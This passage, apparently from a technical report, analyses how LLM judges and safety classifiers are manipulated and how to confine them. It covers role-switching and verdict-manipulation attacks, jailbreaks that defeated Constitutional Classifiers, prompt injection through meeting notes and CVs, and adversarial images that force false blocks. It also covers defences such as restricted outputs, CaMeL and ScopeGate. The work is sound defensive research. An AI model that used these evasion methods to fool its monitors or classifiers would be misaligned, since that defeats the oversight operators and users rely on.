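The model also never leaves the evaluator role, but it returns a wrong verdict. The clearest confused deputy of the four is therefore verdict manipulation, not a role-switching attack.

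A moderation team might send a model the same words as the attacker in the first row. Hardy similarly rejected a blanket ban on output to the compiler's directory because the same request could be proper from someone else. In the framework's parallel example, a customer is not allowed to learn a company's pricing algorithm, but an internal auditor is.

Researchers also sometimes need harmful text. To build the collection used in *Understanding LLM Behavior*, the researchers had an "uncensored" model, which complies with almost any request, write 2,500 responses to harmful questions. They then used a moderation classifier to select the 1,357 that were harmful. The same requests might have looked like an attack if sent to an ordinary chatbot.

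A dispute in June 2026 shows how hard it is to tell the difference from a request alone. Willison (2026) collected accounts of a report in which security specialists gave Claude Fable 5 insecure code. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The specialists then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes. The US government treated this as a jailbreak and restricted access to the model. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report, said the model had worked as intended, because defenders need to find, fix and test flaws.

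If a developer's root-level rules forbid a text to everyone, a model that writes it fails in the same way whether the requester is a moderation team or an attacker, and "jailbreak" describes that failure well. The confused deputy comparison is more useful for material that only some parties may have. Whether the model should write such material depends on whose authority is behind the request, and saying that a request comes from a moderation team does not prove that it does.

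### Privilege escalation and mismatched generalisation

Privilege escalation means gaining access or powers that a system did not grant. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* describes a confused deputy as an intermediary for privilege escalation, so both terms can describe the same attack, one by its result and the other by its method. "Privilege escalation" suits the CV case, because the applicant obtains a decision that only the recruiter could authorise. It suits the grading task poorly, because the user gains only a piece of text and the account's permissions stay the same.

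Refusal can fail when safety training does not fully cover the kinds of input a model can handle, such as ciphers or less common languages. A model may have learned to refuse a request in plain English but not the same request in cipher. This is called "mismatched generalisation" in unsigned notes hosted by CIRCL, a computer security response centre in Luxembourg. According to the notes, more able models can be more vulnerable because they can handle more of the forms that training missed.

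The grading task fits this description if refusal training rarely covered harmful writing presented as assessment. It also resembles another category in the notes, attacks that set a model's other training against its safety training. Role-play is one of the notes' examples, and a grading task could similarly set the model's training to complete a user's task against its training to refuse. The available experiments do not show which explanation is right. Either explains the first case better than "confused deputy" does, because both concern what the model learned and do not require it to hold a permission.

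A guard model that answers a prompt instead of classifying it may have a related problem if its classification training did not cover the prompt's format. Neither explanation fits the CV, since safety training does not normally teach a model to refuse to approve a job applicant.

Developers could test the training explanation by adding varied grading tasks to refusal training, including legitimate ones that the model should complete. If gaps in coverage cause the failure, role-switching attacks should then succeed less often, even when they use a kind of grading task that was not in the training. This would not solve the moderation team's problem, because a model that refuses such requests more reliably would also refuse people who have permission to make them.

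## Ways to separate judging from generating

Refusal training is meant to change what a model will write. An application's designer can also leave the model unchanged and use ordinary software to limit what it reads, what it can do and which of its outputs are passed on. The principles behind these designs are much older than language models.

### Security principles applied to a judge

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised that every program should work with the fewest privileges its job requires, a principle called least privilege. Under it, a model that screens posts for a message board would get the post and the owner's rules, but not a web browser, other users' messages or the power to edit the site. Ordinary software can withhold all of these, but it can't remove the model's ability to write. Least privilege is therefore also a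 reason to choose a judge that is less able to write, if it can still give good verdicts.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimise mechanisms shared by several users, because these can carry information between them. A chatbot that uses the same weights to judge and write is such a mechanism.

Separation of duty splits a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar principle, in which a lock needs two keys held by different parties, such as the lock on a bank's safe-deposit box. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duty central to their model of commercial computer security. In their model, a person who certifies a procedure may not also run it.

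The simplest approach is to have one model write a reply and a different model approve it. Using two copies of the same model achieves little, because an input that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of harmful replies. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of them, but if they always miss the same replies, adding the second judge leaves the miss rate at 10%.

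*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that letting agents route approvals through one another also removes the benefit. The paper rejects the simpler option of telling a model to seek approval before dangerous actions. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The researchers conclude that designers have to build the boundary around the model.

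Agents often have ambient authority as well. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), they act by default as a single principal with full access to every connected tool and all the data. To avoid this, a designer could give the judge a capability with each post that lets it record one verdict, "allow" or "block", on that post only. Because the capability ties the permission to one post, a hostile post could not get the judge to approve a different one, though it might still get itself approved. Writing can't be restricted this way, because a model does not present a capability when it produces a sentence.

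*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the idea of confinement. A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. Similarly, the owner of an application that uses a model as a judge wants to stop the judge from passing harmful text to whoever submitted the post.

Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must keep no memory between calls. A judge meets this rule if it sees each text in a fresh prompt. Fresh prompts would prevent an attack like Bad Likert Judge, in which earlier messages prepare for later ones, but not the failures of Young's guards, which happened on single prompts. Lampson also requires confining any untrusted program that a confined program calls, so if a judge sends its notes to a second model, that model needs the same limits.

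Lampson points out that the program's owner must receive a copy of the customer's bill, and that the program could hide private data in it. A fixed format for bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". A judge's verdict also has to reach somebody, so the designer cannot close that channel but can limit it to very little information.

### Restricting the output to a verdict

With restricted output, the software reads the probabilities that the model gives to the permitted labels as its next token, returns the most likely label and stops before the model writes any prose. The labels must start with different tokens so that the software can tell them apart.

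Suppose a model gives the label "safe" a probability of 1% and the label "unsafe" 3%. The other 96% is spread over tokens that the software ignores. Between the two labels, "unsafe" gets 3 / (1 + 3), or 75%, so the software returns "unsafe". The 96% on other tokens suggests that the model was about to do something other than classify, perhaps to answer the post as Young's guards did. The designer could have the software hold such posts for a person to check. That would follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access unless there is a positive reason to grant it.

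A verdict chosen from N possible outputs can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> N bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| Output | Number of possible outputs | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Probability rounded to three decimal places | 1,001 | 10 bits |
| Explanation of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000<sup>200</sup> | about 3,300 bits |

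The last figure is 200 × log<sub>2</sub> 100,000, or 200 × 16.6. A real explanation carries much less information, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense, but 200 tokens is still enough for a short set of instructions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measure the influence of untrusted text in the same way. Their system allows at most 1 bit of influence through a true-or-false answer and an unlimited amount through a free string.

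Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let one model read untrusted text and send only numbers, true-or-false values and fixed choices to a second model that takes actions. They reason that an integer cannot contain a command, and they keep lists short so that nobody can spell out a message in them. This works when the recipient is a model that has no reason to decode a number, but in a role-switching attack the recipient is the attacker, who could turn a long enough integer back into text.

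A judge's numbers therefore need limits. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) requires a minimum and maximum for every number that its reading model returns. Even then, a standard 64-bit number between 0 and 1 can carry about 62 bits of information, so the software should also round it.

#### Written reasons

Owners often want a judge to explain its verdicts so that staff can check them and users can appeal. But if a written rationale reaches the attacker, the channel is open again. The owner could keep rationales in a log that only staff can read, or have the judge pick from a list of prepared reasons. A list of 32 reasons adds only 5 bits.

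In *Untrusted Content Masking*, some tasks need a free-text answer, such as a contributor's full name. The system shows the user the question, the source text and the proposed answer, which the user can approve, reject or edit. Approval helps because the attacker is a third party, but it would be useless in Bad Likert Judge, where the user is the attacker and wants the text.

A judge may also need to reason in writing before deciding a hard case. The software can discard that reasoning and return only the label. The reasoning might still contain something harmful, but the person who submitted the text would not receive it.

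#### Repeated questions

The limit applies to each verdict, so k verdicts of b bits each can carry up to k × b bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2<sup>20</sup>), which is enough to identify a six-digit code if the attacker can make each answer depend on it. An attacker would need more than 3,300 such answers to get as much information as the 200-token explanation could carry at most. Restricting the output therefore protects long texts better than short secrets. A designer who gives a judge access to secrets also needs to limit the number of questions, though an attacker with several accounts could get around a per-account limit.

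The number of bits can also understate how much a judge helps. An attacker could have an unrestricted model write several drafts, ask a judge to score them for harmfulness, and keep the one that scores highest. The judge would have helped to produce the text without writing any of it.

#### Wrong verdicts

Lampson names two ways a program can still harm its customer once the system has blocked all unauthorised access. It can leak data, or it "may not perform as advertised". Confinement deals only with leaks. Lampson saw no general technical solution to the other problem short of certifying the program.

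A judge with restricted output has the same weakness. A one-bit output can't carry harmful prose, but an attacker can still flip it from "unsafe" to "safe". Lampson thought that poor performance at least left the customer with incorrect outputs as evidence. A wrong label from a safety judge is less useful as evidence, because nobody can tell it is wrong without reading the post.

A single label can also be too coarse. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) discusses a furniture shop's chatbot that uses a classifier to reject questions about other subjects. An attacker can put a question about furniture and an unrelated one in the same message. Because the classifier gives the message a single label, it may let both questions through.

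### Four degrees of separation

Restricting the judge's output depends on the surrounding software to enforce the limit. A programmer might later add a comments field, or a bug might send the model's raw text to users. In either case, what an attacker could get would depend on the model behind the restriction. The table lists the methods from least to most separation.

| Design | What the attacker could get if the restriction failed | Main cost |
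|---|---|---|
| A different prompt on the same weights | Anything the general model can be led to write | Almost nothing beyond running the model |
| An adapter on the same base model | Much of what the general model can write | Labelled examples and a short training run |
| Separate weights | What the smaller or specialised judge can write | A second model to train, run and keep up to date |
| A classifier that cannot write | A label | New training whenever the labels change, and no written reasons |

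An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train for one task while the original weights stay fixed. For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a common design adds two blocks of 4,096 × 16, or 131,072 new weights for 16.8 million original ones (0.8%). One server can switch the adapter on to judge and off to write, so this option needs few extra resources. But if the server fails to load the adapter, it would run the original assistant unchanged.

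Giving the judge its own weights takes more memory and compute. A judge with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and its owner has to run it on every text in addition to the main model. But its developer can choose a small model and leave dangerous technical material out of its training. A second copy of the general model would need as much memory and compute as the first and have almost none of this benefit.

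A classifier can be built without the layer that turns hidden states into token probabilities, so that no prompt can make it write a sentence. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, that layer contains about 410 million weights, while a layer for two labels needs only 8,192. Someone who stole the classifier's weights could still train a new writing layer. When moderation rules change, the developer may have to collect examples and retrain the classifier, whereas a general model can be given the new rules in ordinary language. The classifier may also be less accurate on difficult posts because it cannot reason in writing before choosing a label.

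A general model with restricted output and a true classifier look the same to someone who can only send texts, since both return a label. The general model may well be good enough for a low-risk application. The extra resources a true classifier requires are easier to justify when the judge would otherwise have detailed dangerous knowledge, or when many programmers can change the software around it.

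### Two models with different privileges

Agents need more than a label, because they have to act on what they read. In April 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a name. The privileged model can use that name to have the software show the summary to the user, without reading the summary itself.

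*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in this pattern. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sound plan, and the quarantined model extracts the address. But an instruction hidden in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the agent then sends the document there.

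The researchers' own system, CaMeL, comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). It handles the same request in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and has the quarantined model extract the address in a fixed format.
3. The interpreter tags the address with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the address inherits these tags.
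4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the address is not one the user trusts, it can ask the user first.

An attacker who controls the notes can still change the address. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the injection can only alter a variable's value, which the policy check is meant to catch. CaMeL's "capabilities" are tags that describe data, not references that grant access, so they are closer to the provenance labels that Rajani and colleagues tested. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a November survey, accordingly lists CaMeL under information-flow control, which governs where data may go after a program has received it.

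Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which also labels data and checks the labels before each action. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests for agents. With the checks turned off, practical attacks got through, so the labels protect the agent only when software enforces a policy on them. The extra machinery alone reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by 6.3% compared with a basic design.

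CaMeL's guarantees require more computation and more work from people. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with an undefended agent. In tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. Somebody has to describe the format of every tool's results in advance, because the privileged model writes its program before seeing any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats this as a modest, one-time job. Users also have to write and maintain policies, and Willison worries that people who receive too many requests for approval will start to accept them all.

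#### What the pattern does for a judge

A quarantined model is already close to a well-confined judge because it reads hostile text, has no tools and can return its result in a fixed format. It can also be smaller than the privileged model, since extracting an address is easier than planning a task. A smaller model reduces the resources needed for separate weights.

The two-model pattern protects the agent's actions, but a role-switching attack can succeed without the agent taking any. The pattern therefore helps against such attacks only if the designer also restricts what the quarantined model may return.

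*SPA* (2026) limits its quarantined model in most of the ways a judge would need. The model has no tools and no memory of the plan, must reply in a set format, and explicitly reports failure where the format allows. A judge could similarly have a third label for texts it can't assess. Its output could then carry up to 1.6 bits instead of 1, a small increase that is worth accepting so that the judge doesn't have to guess.

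#### Patterns for reading untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They also say an agent's output should not create risks downstream, such as harmful responses to users. Their paper describes six patterns, including the two-model design, and applies them to ten applications.

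In the most useful pattern for judging, a separate copy of a model reads each document and returns a tightly limited result, and another step combines the results. In one example, each copy returns true or false for whether a file is an invoice. A malicious file can make the system count it as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the system treats any other file.

The same pattern works for screening job applicants. The simplest design puts every CV into one prompt, so a hidden instruction in one CV can promote its author or discredit other applicants. In the safer design, a separate model scores each CV or reduces it to fixed fields, such as years of experience, and ordinary software ranks the results. A dishonest applicant can still raise their own rank. If the recruiter then asks a model to summarise the best CVs in prose, hidden instructions in those CVs can influence the summary.

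Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the remaining risk partly because an attacker could get the same result honestly, by sending a real invoice or a better CV. This reasoning does not apply to a safety judge, because an attacker has no honest way to get a harmful post labeled "safe". A single false verdict therefore defeats the filter's purpose, even if the judge labels every other post correctly.

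Jacob and colleagues show how much an agent can do with narrow results. In one of their three case studies, a shopping agent has to learn from product reviews that anyone could have written. A quarantined model rates each review with two whole numbers from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. Each review therefore contributes at most 2 × log<sub>2</sub> 11, or about 6.9 bits. The attack success rate fell to zero in all three studies. The researchers excluded misleading input from their threat model, so they do not count a fake review that earns a 10 as an attack.

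Narrow results also discard information. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that the quarantined model has to compress everything it has read, even though the privileged model may need only a small part of it for its next decision. This is less of a problem for a judge than for most agents, because the owner usually knows beforehand which verdicts are needed.

#### Dropping privileges

David C quotes Willison and Bista's rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is reading. Read literally, the rule would have the odd effect of stopping a judge from approving a stranger's post, because the stranger has no right to approve it. The judge could still block the post, because the stranger could have chosen not to publish it.

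A board with a few dozen posts a day could work like this, with a person releasing whatever the judge does not block. The owner of a large board would have to let the verdict take effect without that review and remove the judge's other powers. David C suggests assuming that an attacker might gain direct use of whatever tools the model has. For a judge, that means asking what would happen if authors could choose their own verdicts. The owner might accept the risk if an unqualified applicant would get an interview, but perhaps not if the verdict releases a payment.

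### Marking the boundary inside the model

The designs described so far assume that the model will sometimes confuse instructions with data. Other methods try to make the model better at telling them apart. Instruction hierarchy training ranks the message roles, while StruQ and SecAlign, both from 2025, train the model to respect a marked boundary between instructions and data.

Architectural separation changes how the model represents its input. ASIDE, a 2025 proposal by Zverev and colleagues, rotates the vector that represents each data token, so the same word has a different representation as data than as an instruction. Because every token's vector then indicates its type, the model does not have to keep track of the last role tag. The later layers still process both types together, so the model has to learn to treat them differently.

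These methods, like other labels for a text's source, could help a guard model more than they would help a chat model whose own user sets up the grading task.

#### Wrapping untrusted text as a tool result

In May 2026, Gros and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether the existing hierarchy could protect judges. Tool results have the lowest rank, so they put the text to be judged inside a made-up tool result. They expected this to make judges harder to manipulate.

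The researchers tested seven models on three tasks: marking arithmetic answers right or wrong, scoring replies from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two replies. For each arrangement of the prompt, an attacking model wrote a text meant to win a favourable verdict. For seven rounds, it tried the text on 20 items and used the results to revise it. The researchers then tested the best version on 60 new items. They repeated this 18 times per arrangement, using three attacking models.

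Wrapping did not generally help. In 60 comparisons between prompts with and without it, the attack success rate was higher with wrapping in 29, lower in one, and not clearly different in 30. The results were clearest on the arithmetic task, where wrapping was worse in 17 of 21 comparisons. The table shows average attack success rates on that task. The warning told the judge not to trust the candidate's answer.

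| Model | Everything in one user message | Tool result | Separate system message with a warning | Tool result with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-26b | 48% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8b | 89% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

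A plain warning worked very well for GPT-5.4 but not consistently. Across all tasks and models, a warning clearly lowered the success rate in 7 of 42 comparisons and raised it in 3.

Gros and Gleave suggest that models may trust tool results because tools usually return correct information during training. Search results and calculator outputs are often more reliable than the user, even though the model should not follow instructions in them. A tool tag therefore signals both that the text has no authority and that it is probably true. The second signal can do more damage when the model is acting as a judge.

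The yes-or-no task was the easiest to attack, and comparing two replies was the hardest. Without wrapping, attacks on the comparison task succeeded less than 10% of the time for most models. The attacker did not know where its reply would appear, so always pushing the judge towards one position could succeed at most half the time. A yes-or-no verdict carries the least information of the three outputs, so limiting the judge's output does not make the verdict itself harder to manipulate.

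The scoring task also shows how free text can make verdicts less reliable. The software took the first score in the judge's reply, so an attack could succeed by getting the judge to repeat a high score early on, even if its final score was low. Using the last score instead often reduced attack success rates sharply, though wrapping still looked worse in 11 of 18 comparisons. Software that read only the probabilities of the permitted scores would not have this problem.

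These results come from one search method with a fixed budget, and from models at their default settings. In a small extra test on the arithmetic task, letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before answering reduced attack success with wrapping to 27%. Leading models released since May might also do better. Training could also teach models to treat a tool tag as a real boundary, but an owner who relies on one should test it on the judge they use.

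### Which tools exist and who may use them

If a judge or agent can act, the software that carries out its actions can also check them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examines whether common toolkits for building agents do this. It covers LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. The paper's "capability gates" control which tools an agent has, and are not capabilities in the security sense.

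LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let a developer choose which tools an agent can call. By default, none of them checks whether a call is allowed with its specific values, such as the account number or amount, and blocks it if not. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool that the model named and run it with the values the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit also limits the types of action and what its access key permits, but it still passes on the model's amounts and customer names. Developers can add their own checks to any of them.

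In a demonstration with a mock payment system, Mellafe Zuvic supplied a compromised model's output, which contained a tool call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain ran the call. The tool was on the agent's list and the account number had the right format, but nothing compared the number with the merchant's approved accounts.

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, makes that comparison. It allows a call only if the tool is on a list, restricted values such as account numbers are approved, and any amount is below a ceiling. Some calls also need a key that prevents repeats. The operator writes these rules, and no model can change them. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could learn from earlier refusals. It also allowed all 10 legitimate calls in a separate test, but with so few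 calls, the true rate of false refusals could be as high as about 26%. Nobody independent of the designer ran these tests.

ScopeGate's rules check the values in a call but don't track whose text led to it. If a stranger's email persuades an agent to send an approved account a refund below the ceiling, the call passes. CaMeL's tags could catch this case because they show that the request depended on the email.

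If a judge can publish posts, a check on values would confirm that it is publishing the post under review. But the owner still wouldn't know whether the judge approved the post on its merits or because the author had hidden an instruction in it.

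## Language models as safety classifiers

A safety classifier usually has no tools, but its verdict determines what people may send or read. Because ordinary software acts on that verdict, an attacker can misuse the classifier's authority even if the model stays in its evaluator role.

### The authority behind a verdict

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, describe the usual arrangement as a function. For an image I and a text prompt T, a guard model G returns

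G(I, T) = (y, c)

where y is "safe" or "unsafe" and c is the category of risk if y is "unsafe". The software passes safe requests to the main model. It rejects unsafe ones and tells the user which category they broke. The guard can therefore release or block a request, which the person who wrote the request cannot do.

The guard also has permission to read text that the user is not allowed to see. A classifier that checks the model's output reads replies that may never reach the user, and its prompt may contain moderation rules that the owner keeps confidential.

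### Letting harmful text through

An author who gets a harmful post labelled "safe" has used the classifier's power to release the post. This is verdict manipulation, and it is a confused deputy problem in the strict sense, like the CV with a hidden instruction.

In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reported an automated attack that beat both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack's only feedback was whether each attempt was flagged. The researchers conclude that an effective defence probably has to monitor batches of requests as well as single ones.

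Even when a classifier correctly flags a reply, the surrounding software can also fail to stop it in time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that one participant seemed to have completely defeated an early version of Anthropic's system during testing. This happened because a bug in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

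### Blocking harmless text for an attacker

Shi and colleagues studied the opposite misuse, in which an attacker makes a guard reject other people's harmless requests. The attacker alters an ordinary picture in ways the researchers describe as imperceptible, then posts it online. When someone downloads the picture and uploads it with a request, such as asking for an edit, the guard blocks the request.

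The researchers tested four guard models that check images and text together. They paired altered pictures with realistic requests that they had not used to make the alterations. The guards wrongly blocked 70.4% to 85.9% of these pairs, depending on the guard, the set of pictures and the size of the alteration. They blocked at most 0.4% when the pictures were unaltered. The attacker could usually also choose which violation the guard falsely reported, such as violent crime or sexual content. In tests on two of the guards, 76.7% to 80.6% of attempts produced the intended category. A service that penalises repeated violations might then punish an innocent user.

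This attack required full access to the guard's weights. Pictures prepared for one guard fooled the others less than 4% of the time, so an owner who runs a popular open model unchanged is much more exposed than one with a private classifier. Simple processing helped only a little. Compressing the pictures reduced the success rate against one guard from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61.4%.

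Text classifiers may have the same weakness. Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, took harmless requests and added a string of characters designed to make a chat model comply with harmful ones. Eight classifiers flagged 68% to 100% of the altered requests, but at most 2% of the originals. These flags may not have been errors, since the string is itself a sign of an attack. But Anthropic's classifiers also check files and search results, so a stranger could in principle get someone else's request blocked by planting text there.

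Forced false alarms resemble forged web requests in that the victim sends a request containing something the attacker prepared. The attacker has no right to cancel that request, but the guard does.

### Revealing what the classifier has read

A guard that explains why it blocked a reply may repeat part of that reply. There is less evidence that guards are misused this way than that they give wrong verdicts. The closest evidence comes from gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning is unrestricted and can contain language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies or does not reflect the policy the model is applying. The report does not measure how often the reasoning contains usable harmful detail.

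OpenAI tested whether users could extract confidential instructions from the models. The larger model resisted 99.3% of attempts and the smaller one 86.7%. The tests used chat, which OpenAI does not recommend for these models, so the rates might differ during classification. A classifier that did leak its owner's confidential rules would be a confused deputy in the strict sense.

### How guard models give their verdicts

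Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced with NVIDIA, says that a guard model "doesn't chat, answer questions, or complete user tasks", but Young's tests showed that many guard models still can.

*RealGuard* (2026) sorts guards by how they reach a label and when they explain it. Some, such as Llama Guard 3, give the label directly, but even these usually generate it as ordinary text. *ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama Guard models occasionally gave no definite label and that another guard often added unrelated text. Unless software restricts the output, only training keeps such a model from writing something other than a label.

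Other guards write their reasons before the label. According to *ReasoningGuard* (2025), GuardReasoner learned to generate intermediate steps and use them in its decision. ThinkGuard instead gives the label first, then any categories of harm, and then a critique that justifies them. The critique cannot change a label that the model has already given, so an owner who wants only the label can stop the output after it.

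Training a classifier on critiques might still improve its accuracy. Wen and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 on both critiques and labels, which raised its accuracy on one test set from 65.2% to 81.2%. Training it on labels alone raised accuracy to 79.1%, so the critiques account for only about 2 of the 16 percentage points.

The *RealGuard* model reasons in its hidden states without writing out the steps. A separate decoder writes a short explanation on request. An owner could let staff use the decoder and give the public only the verdict.

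| Design | What it returns | How far it separates judging from writing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | A label and a category, as text | By training only |
| ThinkGuard | A label, then a critique | The owner can stop after the label |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Reasoning, then a label | The software can discard the reasoning, but the model can still chat |
| *RealGuard* | A label, with an explanation on request | A separate decoder writes the explanation |
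| Anthropic's first output classifier | A score after each token | The software uses only the score |
| A linear probe | A score after each token | The probe cannot write |

#### Reading the scores

Researchers often compare guards by their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

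A classifier's F1 score depends on how common harmful text is. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its F1 is about 0.94. If 1,000 of a million real messages were harmful, it would flag 900 harmful and 9,990 harmless ones, and its F1 would be about 0.15. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports the share of harmful text caught and the share of harmless text allowed. For a live service, the share of real traffic that a classifier refuses is more informative than F1.

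### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its classifiers. The first version, from January 2025, used a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted categories of content. A model without safety training wrote requests and replies for each category, and software translated, reworded and disguised them. Anthropic used these examples to train one classifier for users' requests and another for the main model's replies.

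The reply classifier has an extra layer that gives a score after each token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the software stops the reply. Sharma and colleagues trained it with two terms:

L = λ · L<sub>next token</sub> + Σ L<sub>harm</sub>(y, p<sub>t</sub>)

The label y indicates whether the full reply is harmful, p<sub>t</sub> is the estimate after token t, and the sum adds up the errors in those estimates. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps training the model to predict text, so the classifier probably keeps some ability to write text, but the software reads only the score.

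According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, this version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in a public challenge found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject.

#### Reading the request and reply together

Checking requests and replies separately missed some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the request. These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

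The new system's "exchange classifier" reads each reply alongside the request. This made it more robust but also more expensive, so the researchers added a cheaper first stage that sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the main model's own hidden states:

p<sub>t</sub> = σ(W · ψ<sub>t</sub> + b)

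Here ψ<sub>t</sub> is the list of hidden-state numbers at token t, training sets W and b, and σ turns the result into a probability. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed ψ<sub>t</sub>. For a model with 27 billion weights, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

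If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computation relative to first version | High-risk failures per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
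|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and external classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of computation, and Anthropic says it adds only about 1% when guarding Claude Opus 4. The drop in refusals is smaller than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first version in 2025, but the rebuilt first version refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its 0.05% rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the researchers recorded what the system would have blocked.

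The evidence on robustness is weaker because failures were rare. Testers found one high-risk failure in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the first version's failure rate, they would have expected about 3.7. If failures occur independently, testers would still find one or none at that rate roughly 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

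No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the reward programme did find some for the version with two external classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Given the automated attack reported in February, Constitutional Classifiers should not be treated as unbreakable.

Kumar, Birur and colleagues, who work for a company that sells guardrails, argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025) that no system can minimise missed harm, false alarms and delay at once. This is true when only a single classifier's threshold changes, because catching more harmful text then means flagging more harmless text. But a better design can improve on an older one in every respect, as Anthropic's final system did on its first.

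### Policies supplied as input

Anthropic's classifiers learn their rules in training, while other guard models are given the rules each time they run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes two inputs, a policy and the text to classify under it. A gaming forum could use one policy to find posts about cheating, and a shop could use another to find fake reviews, without retraining the model. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has built-in categories, which an owner can redefine in an optional part of the prompt.

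The policy determines how the classifier uses its authority over every text it judges. Anyone who can edit the policy can get harmful text released or harmless text blocked, so permission to edit it must not come from the text being judged or from that text's author.

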